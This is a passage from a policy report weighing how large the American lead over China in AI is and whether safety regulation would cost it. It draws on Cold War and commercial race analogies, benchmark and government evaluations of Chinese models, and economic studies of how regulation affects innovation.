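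Evidence that Germany had no atomic bomb built up slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German weapon was unlikely but refused to treat this as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists following the Allied armies in search of German atomic research, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called this evidence "irrefutable" (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). At the time he was less sure, and Groves was not satisfied until the spring of 1945.

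The project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left because he thought the reason for his work had gone, but his colleagues stayed. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious atomic programme.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. They argue that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons, freed resources worth 0.4% of American output in 1944, and left Soviet spies with less to steal. Starting the project seems easier to defend than failing to reconsider it, because nobody had settled in advance what evidence about Germany would be enough to stop. Officials who cite China as a reason for weak AI rules could say what evidence about China would change their minds, but Trump's two main deregulatory orders contain no such test.

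### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first two artificial satellites that autumn. In December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

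The agencies had lowered their forecast by February 1960, but it was still far too high. The table uses figures from an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*.

| Date | Actual number of Soviet launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

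The analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about deployment. The first Soviet ICBM flew well, so they expected Moscow to build it in large numbers. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these bulky missiles while engineers worked on a smaller one. American spy planes had covered only part of the country, so the analysts reasoned that there might be missiles they had not seen. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by claiming in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The CIA accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June.

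There were reasons for doubt even then. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found signs of them. Air Force generals replied that the intelligence agencies were missing the evidence.

The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat because it operated American bombers and land-based missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower and more accurate estimates. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate "supported the short-term interests of the individual services". Several influential senators sided with the Air Force, including Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in that year's presidential election and won.

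Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, helped to correct the error. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, in a document reprinted as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former presidential adviser, who remembered the estimate as "exactly four" missiles, but that number comes from later analysis. The Air Force still believed there were about 50, partly because of Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy", though hostility was weak evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

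Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he had found no missile gap. The administration still expanded the American force, eventually to 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush to build ICBMs hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

But the Soviet Union caught up. By mid-1964 American intelligence put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers, according to another estimate published by the State Department. In the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later built, and found that most had been too low. In *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, Trachtenberg (2020) uses Wohlstetter's work to reject the idea that the United States started the race. American officials were wrong about a missile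 gap in 1961, but that doesn't mean they could have ignored Soviet missiles for the rest of the decade.

The case is most useful for AI as an example of people assuming that a successful test meant a large deployed force. Kimi K3's first place on a coding ranking, which Sacks treated as a warning, shows that a Chinese company can build a strong model. It is little evidence of how many such models China can run or how widely its industry and armed forces use them.

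### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The treaty against biological weapons is the strongest example for people who distrust restraint. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the two superpowers signed a convention banning the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told a congressional committee that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, months before the signing.

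The Soviet biological weapons programme became illegal when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, but it continued until at least 1992. It had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest such programme ever undertaken.

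This time American intelligence underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Under the Microscope*, a study of declassified American documents, attributes the error mainly to how much work on a vaccine can look like work on a weapon. American officials became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The size of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main laboratories, defected to Britain in October 1989.

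Exposure didn't end the programme either. American and British leaders and diplomats raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, Russia still barred outsiders from three military laboratories. A critic of AI agreements can fairly point out that the United States gave up a class of weapons while its rival made the same promise and broke it for nearly two decades.

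However, the treaty had no inspections, because American and Soviet negotiators removed them from Britain's draft. The case is therefore good evidence against relying on a promise that nobody can check, but much weaker evidence against an agreement with verification. American restraint also may not have put the country at much of a disadvantage. Soviet delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, both sides had nuclear weapons, and most of the people known to have died because of the programme were Soviet citizens. Restraint under an AI agreement would be riskier, because advanced AI has far more military and commercial uses than anthrax.

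In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) attributes the programme's expansion largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who worried that Soviet biology was falling behind. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party's leaders would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas infers that he persuaded them by arguing that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs. The programme's secrecy makes his inference hard to confirm.

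American agencies may have made the argument more believable. For a time after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. A 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), says this deception "may have led" to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. These claims could both be true, since the false report might have influenced which weapons the Soviets built without being the reason they violated the treaty.

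### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union developed a similar aircraft, the Tu-144. When the American airline Pan Am took options on Concorde in June 1963, President Kennedy quickly announced an American competitor. Supporters forecast sales of several hundred aircraft and feared that the United States would lose its dominance in airliners. The government agreed to pay most of the development cost, and Boeing won the contract with a larger and faster design.

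Critics objected to the expense, the noise around airports and the sonic booms, and later to possible damage to the ozone layer. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion.

The foreign competition was real and ahead of Boeing. The Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969, while Boeing never completed a prototype. But there was hardly any market for supersonic airliners. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde, 14 aircraft in all, and they retired it in 2003. A Tu-144 crashed at the 1973 Paris Air Show, killing 14 people, and the type later carried passengers for only about seven months. Fuel prices rose, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land. Boeing did much better with the 747, which was slower than Concorde but could carry several times as many passengers.

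American officials judged their rivals' progress correctly but overestimated the value of building a supersonic airliner. Bauschard's question about what an AI lead would be a lead in also applies here, because it was possible to have the world's fastest airliner and only a minor share of the airliner business. Europe did benefit from Concorde, including through engineering experience that later helped Airbus compete with Boeing. Thousands of Boeing workers lost their jobs when the American project was cancelled.

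The analogy is weakest on demand. Airlines had mostly lost interest in supersonic aircraft by the time they could buy them, whereas AI companies already have large numbers of paying customers. Someone who thinks winning the AI race would be worth little has to explain why those customers will leave or why being first will not help a company keep them.

### New York and London

In January 2007 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, and Senator Charles Schumer released a report they had commissioned from the consulting firm McKinsey. It warned that New York could lose its position as the world's financial capital within ten years. London was attracting more new share listings, which McKinsey attributed partly to its single regulator, which relied on broad principles and had a reputation for a light touch. McKinsey recommended cheaper audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after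 the Enron fraud, and fewer lawsuits against companies. It also urged American regulators to avoid bank capital rules that would put American banks at a disadvantage abroad. Some proposals, such as more visas for skilled workers, did not involve loosening financial rules.

London's gains were real, but its regulation proved a poor model. Depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a British bank, in September 2007, and a year later the government had to rescue much larger banks. The regulator's own chairman, Adair Turner, criticised its earlier approach in 2009, and Parliament later replaced the agency.

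The report was not to blame for the 2008 crisis. Lenders had already made most of the bad mortgages when it appeared, and few of its proposals took effect before the crisis. Those that did, such as simpler audits and acceptance of foreign accounting standards, had little to do with mortgages.

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 left most privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset, outside federal regulation. One of its stated purposes was to improve the competitive position of American financial firms. The insurer AIG, which ran much of its derivatives business from London, used these contracts to guarantee mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to pay, and the US government had to rescue it. Stricter rules could plausibly have limited that particular failure.

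It is harder to say whether they would have prevented the whole crisis. The majority on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed widespread failures of regulation. Three dissenting members put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and pointed out that countries with quite different rules had also suffered. Under either account, weak rules could have made the damage worse.

Ten years after McKinsey's forecast, New York was still one of the two leading financial centres, although Congress had tightened financial regulation considerably in 2010. Britain had tightened its rules as well, so this isn't a clean test of whether strict rules drive business away. For AI, it is at least a warning against copying a rival's rules just because the rival is growing quickly, since that growth may depend on risks that have not yet caused harm.

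### Who misjudged whom

Foreign threats do not always turn out to be exaggerated. American officials overestimated the rival in the first two cases and underestimated it in the third. In the two commercial cases, they were roughly right about the rival's progress but wrong about the value of that progress or how safely the rival had achieved it.

Overestimating a rival did more to speed up these races, though. Fear of German physicists helped to launch the Manhattan Project, and fear of Soviet missiles helped to expand the American missile force. If Zilinskas is right about Ovchinnikov, fear of American biologists helped to drive the Soviet germ weapons programme. The United States underestimated that programme and, mostly, did too little about it as a result.

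Overestimating a rival can be reasonable. If Groves worried needlessly about a German bomb, the United States wasted money and effort, but if he stopped worrying too soon, such a bomb might have destroyed London. When underestimating a threat would do much more harm than overestimating it, officials may sensibly prepare for it even if they consider it unlikely. This argument is weaker for AI if racing could itself cause a catastrophe, because an overestimate might then do as much harm as an underestimate. How far officials should lean toward the pessimistic view of China therefore depends partly on how dangerous they think American AI is.

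Many of the people who made or repeated the overestimates had something to gain. Compton got a larger programme, the Air Force had an argument for more missiles, and Ovchinnikov's colleagues got laboratories. Rivals can also benefit from being overestimated. Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in missiles he did not have, and Zilinskas describes a similar Soviet effort to exaggerate the country's chemical weapons, which worried senior American officials. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who thinks that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that other countries could waste great effort trying to match them.

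In today's dispute, developers that want fewer rules benefit from the belief that China is close behind, as do developers that want tighter chip controls on China. This interest is a reason to prefer estimates of China's progress from people whose budgets don't depend on the answer, though it doesn't make the developers' claims false.

Even an accurate estimate doesn't show how a rival will respond. War on the Rocks describes Cold War studies prompted by concern that American policy relied too much on an "action-reaction" model, in which each side builds weapons because the other does. Trachtenberg likewise cites the strategist Colin Gray, who thought each country's own circumstances drove its arms programme. If China is developing AI mainly for domestic reasons, its pace would change little whether the United States slowed down or sped up.

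### The choice of cases

Five cases cannot show how often fears of a rival are justified, especially since the missile gap is famous because the fear was wrong. Belfield and Ruhl discuss only two historical races and consider both mistaken, although they accept that some sprints are justified.

Supporters of speed could point to other cases. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. Truman then had to decide whether to develop the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against it, partly in the hope that American restraint would set an example. Truman went ahead in January 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would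 have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and exploited it.

Nobody can test what would have happened if these decisions had gone the other way. If the United States had stopped work on the atomic bomb in late 1944, nuclear weapons might have arrived years later, or the Soviet Union might have built one first.

### Where AI differs

Governments ran or paid for the weapons programmes, and Congress could stop the supersonic airliner by refusing to fund it. Private investors pay for most frontier AI development in the United States, so Congress cannot halt it simply by withholding money. Officials also depend heavily on the developers for information about the technology they might regulate, whereas in 1960 the Air Force had to defend its figures against the CIA, the Army and the Navy.

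It is easier to check a rival's AI than it was to count missiles hidden in the Urals, because anyone can test a model that a Chinese company has released. Models that a developer keeps for its own use are harder to assess. Even an accurate estimate can go out of date within months.

AI can also be copied faster than earlier technologies. Soviet spies had detailed information about the American atomic bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce the materials and test a copy. French police arrested the head of the Soviet airline's Paris office in 1965 with Concorde documents, yet the Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, still failed. A thief who copies a finished AI model's parameters can run it as soon as he has enough chips. An advantage gained by hurrying may therefore disappear much sooner than the American nuclear monopoly did. But if AI systems can do most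 of the work of building better ones, a lead of a few months might grow until the rival could not catch up, which neither the weapons nor the airliners made possible.

The other large difference is the risk of losing control. Missiles and airliners can fail, but they don't pursue goals of their own. Pathogens are closer to AI in that they can spread after an accident. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth, and calculated from known physics that it would not. AI developers have no comparable calculation showing that a system more capable than they are would stay under their control.

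## Measurements of the American lead over China

In late 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese AI models four to nine months behind the best American ones. They differ partly because China's position has changed, but mostly because testers compare different models on different tasks.

### General capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates China's lag on a given day by finding how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day. Epoch AI found that the lag since 2023 averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 from April of that year, so the lag was more than eight months.

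Another estimate, by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, gives a lag of only four months, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. They used data for January to late May 2026 and a lenient test that counted an open model as caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better statistically. When they required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

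Edwards and Emberson also found that open models were eight ECI points behind on average. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so eight points is about seven months of progress. The same data can support estimates of a four, six or seven-month lag. Even seven months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies sometimes don't release their best models.

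### Why open against closed is not China against America

The gap between American and Chinese models usually looks similar to the gap between closed and open models, because most leading American models are closed and most leading Chinese ones are open-weight. But either gap can change without the other. If OpenAI published the parameters of its best model, the gap between open and closed models would vanish without any Chinese company having improved. If Alibaba built a better model and sold access to it without publishing the parameters, China would gain on the United States while open models stayed where they were. Alibaba already withholds the parameters of some of its models, and American companies publish the parameters of some of theirs.

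The two gaps also matter for different dangers. A criminal group can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the open-weight lag indicates how long defenders have to prepare for hostile use. Dominance depends on the best models each country has, including unreleased ones. The four-month figure is the most lenient measure of the open-weight lag and does not measure the American lead over China.

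### Government tests

CAISI tests Chinese models under a directive in Trump's 2025 action plan. It gives many models the same tasks and uses a statistical method from school examinations to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93% of the time.

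DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of only two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. On a private programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, even unintentionally, so the private results are probably more informative.

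A similar thing happened in June with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at multi-step tasks, while officials in Washington were still arguing about how to release Fable 5. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and well below Opus 4.6 on the private programming test.

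The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant one. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI belongs to the department that administers chip export controls, and a wide gap makes those controls look successful. But a wide gap also weakens the administration's argument against domestic rules, so it isn't obvious which result officials would prefer. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

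### Cyber capability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but in simulated attacks on whole networks it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

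The models AISI tested were also cheap. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with an Anthropic model, and so may not need the best model.

In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the head of technology at an Indian testing company says that what took ten months now takes four, and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". AISI had warned against this kind of projection. In its comparison, open models had matched American models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

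Kimi K3 was an early test of whether Chinese developers could match that jump. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model in July, and Sacks treated it as a warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved attacking part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models.

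However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated company had no active defenders, but many real organisations are also poorly defended. Chinese models reached a dangerous level of capability despite a wide American lead.

### Gaps in percentages

In October the analysis firm Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%, down from 9% in May. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best entry scored 83.4. The state-run newspaper China Daily called this the smallest gap on record in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

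Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field published in April, gave a similar figure. The best American model was 2.7% ahead in March in a ranking where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The AI Index concluded that the performance gap had effectively closed.

These percentages do not show how many months China is behind. On an easy test, most good models score near the top and the differences look small, as they did on CAISI's mathematics problems. Human voters may also not notice that one model is better at difficult work if both give pleasant answers to an ordinary question. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports late November scores from a harder collection of tests by Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored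 47, which is 28% lower.

The table collects the estimates that researchers have expressed in months, or that follow directly from release dates.

| Source | Comparison | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | General | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
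| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | Leading open and closed models, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, both released later in 2026. The outlet's own guess is that the gap will reach nine months as the United States restricts China's access to chips and developers make their models harder to copy. Six to nine months is a sensible range for general capability in late 2026, and matches the range Sacks gave in June. None of these figures covers models that either country's developers have kept secret.

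### The DeepSeek shock

People who expect China to catch up suddenly often have January 2025 in mind. On the 20th of that month, DeepSeek, a small Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called R1. Anyone could download R1, which worked through problems step by step before answering, a method OpenAI had introduced the previous September. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost only about $5.6 million.

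DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart. On 27 January the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the losses in American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Trump called R1 a wake-up call, and two weeks later Vance gave his speech in Paris against excessive regulation.

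The episode showed that a little-known Chinese company could reproduce an important American advance in about four months, and that the early export controls had left Chinese developers with enough chips to do so. Gul thinks China's strength is the number of companies that can do this. Moonshot and Z.ai have each produced the best Chinese model at some point since, which supports his view.

But R1 did not bring China level with the United States. On Epoch AI's index it scored below OpenAI's o1, which was already on sale, and China's lag grew during the rest of 2025. The $5.6 million excluded salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases, so it can't be compared with an American company's whole budget. Share prices fell mostly because of fear that cheap models would reduce spending on chips, which is a separate issue from whether China or the United States was ahead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues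 (2026) even claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They do think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that made Anthropic rich.

R1 was also weak evidence that export controls had failed. DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the American limits, and the US government closed that loophole in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

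### Chips, electricity and researchers

Benchmarks measure existing models, so analysts predict whether China will close the gap by looking at the resources it has to build the next ones.

China's main weakness is chips. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion when running a model. Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips, but then it has to manufacture many more. In a 2025 study of large AI computing clusters, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity and China about 15%, though their data covered only a fraction of all clusters. Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models because it lost access to advanced chips in other Asian countries.

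China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks this matters little in the short run because Chinese companies lack the chips to turn the power into computing. But cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical. If China learned to make enough of them while American data centres were waiting for grid connections, its advantage in electricity would matter much more.

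Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, also doubts that China is winning the competition for researchers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and can offer less computing power for experiments. More worryingly for the United States, Stanford's AI Index found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017. Most of those already in the country may stay, but an American lead that relies on immigrants could still shrink over a decade. That decline would be too slow to affect whether a developer can spare a few months for caution now.

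When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, no one had a clear answer. If officials respond to every American gain by worrying about another Chinese strength, even a two-year lead won't persuade them to accept a safety rule.

### Using AI widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that inventing a technology first matters less than spreading it through the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. They raise a country's productivity only after many ordinary companies have learned to use them, which usually takes decades.

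In the late 19th century, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this largely to how widely Americans adopted machine tools and to schools that trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics. Many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy, but the United States had more software engineers and used computers in more industries.

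If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead in frontier models will not decide which country dominates. Ding has argued that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. The current evidence is mixed. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans and 16% of working-age Chinese people used AI tools in the second half of 2025, although an American company can only roughly measure use in China. But Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. American companies also build products on Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap. For example, Cursor's coding model is based on one, according to The Decoder.

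Ding's argument changes which domestic rules seem likely to hurt American competitiveness. A law that makes a few large developers report accidents hardly affects how quickly hospitals and factories adopt AI, whereas fifty different state laws on AI in hiring, lending and medicine might slow adoption considerably. On this view, Colorado's original law matters more to the competition than it would if the contest were only about frontier models. But some rules encourage adoption, since a hospital is more likely to buy a tool if it can trust the safety tests.

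The argument is weakest for uses of AI that don't depend on the wider economy adopting it. An intelligence agency with a model like Mythos could break into foreign networks even if no factory in its country used AI. Ding's cases are also a poor guide to AI that improves itself, because neither machine tools nor computers carried out the research that improved them.

### What a 30-day review costs

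The size of the lead helps show how much a delay would matter. Suppose the government reviews each new frontier model for 30 days and the lead is four months, which is the lowest estimate above and so the least favourable to regulation. If the review does nothing but delay the model, it shortens the lead by a quarter.

It costs less if, as ChinaTalk suggests, Chinese developers have to wait for the same releases. Testing can also begin before the developer has finished the model. The lead shrinks by

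(r − t)(1 − f),

where r is the length of the review in days, t is the number of those days that overlap with development, and f is the fraction of any delay that passes on to the follower. The second and third cases in the table assume that f is one half. This is only an illustration, as nobody has a good estimate of it.

| Case | Delay to release | Lead lost | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
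| Pure delay | 30 days | 30 days | 25% |
| Follower learns from releases | 30 days | 15 days | 12.5% |
| Follower learns, and 20 days of testing overlap with development | 10 days | 5 days | 4% |

If the lead is eight months, all these shares are half as large.

The loss also happens only once if the developer can keep working during the review. Every model then comes out a month later than it would have, but the time between releases does not increase. The June 2026 order works this way because it delays access for outsiders but lets the developer use the new model in its own research.

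A rule that stops a developer from using a new model to build the next one shortens the American lead much more, because each generation of models adds another delay. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a four-month lead in two generations or fewer, if AI did nearly all the research and China learned nothing from American releases. Those conditions are extreme, but supporters of such a rule expect AI to do more and more of the research. They need either a longer lead or reason to believe that China will slow down as well.

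### Whether China is in the same race

A lead matters most if both countries are pursuing the same goal. American officials often assume that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that Americans have treated it as an established fact, without good evidence, that China is racing to build superintelligence. He considers this belief dangerous because it helps to defeat regulation and could become true if Beijing concludes from American behaviour that it has to race.

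Chinese policy documents mostly support Ding's view of the race over Amodei's. The national AI plan of 2017 aimed to make China a world leader in the field by 2030, but it was chiefly about industry, public services and defence. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the government published its "AI Plus" policy, which sets no date for building AGI. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of the population or market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

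The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek says its purpose is to develop AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. The city of Beijing published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023, and the Politburo used the same phrase that April. It is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as an ordinary chatbot, so translators can make the same document sound ambitious or modest. Researchers at CSET have argued that China's effort to put AI into factories and robots is a route to AGI, and that Americans overlook it because it differs from their own approach.

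Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right that the public record does not show a state-led sprint, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. A company can build a dangerous system without orders from Beijing, and Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly if an American model frightened them, as Mythos frightened many governments. A government can also hide what it is doing behind its published plans, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

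How China allocates its advanced chips would be better evidence than speeches of whether it is trying to reach superintelligence first. It has too few of these chips to supply all its developers generously, so a serious attempt would probably require the government to take them from some companies and concentrate them in one project. The AI Plus policy instead spreads China's limited computing power across the whole economy.

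## Studies of what regulation costs innovation

A 30-day review obviously delays a company, but most AI rules don't make anyone wait. They require documents, tests and precautions, which could slow a company by using up money and staff or by making new products less profitable. Economists' best studies of such effects in other industries found that regulation can reduce innovation considerably. But those studies counted patents, apps and investment deals rather than months of delay, and they mostly covered companies far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

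### French companies near 50 employees

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, compares French companies with each other to find out whether regulation reduces innovation. Comparing countries would be a poor test, because heavily regulated countries differ from others in many other ways. Once a French company has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and take on several other duties.

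A company with 48 employees therefore has a reason not to innovate, since a successful invention might require it to hire enough people to cross the threshold. Consistent with this theory, the share of companies with new patents drops sharply just below 50 employees. Aghion and colleagues also found that when foreign demand for companies' exports rose for reasons outside their control, companies normally responded with more patents, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

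The economists then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The duties had the same effect as a 2.6% tax on profits, reducing innovation by 5.7% and lowering annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from companies that had already grown past the threshold.

If an AI rule slowed a frontier developer by 5.7%, the developer would lose about three weeks of progress a year. Over several years, that would add up to a noticeable part of a six-to-nine-month lead. But the French duties are probably much heavier than the current state laws on frontier AI. A works council costs more as the payroll grows, whereas a developer of any size can write a single safety plan.

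California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer with revenue of $490 million might hold back as the French companies did. The companies responsible for the American lead are far above the revenue threshold, so they can't avoid those duties by staying small.

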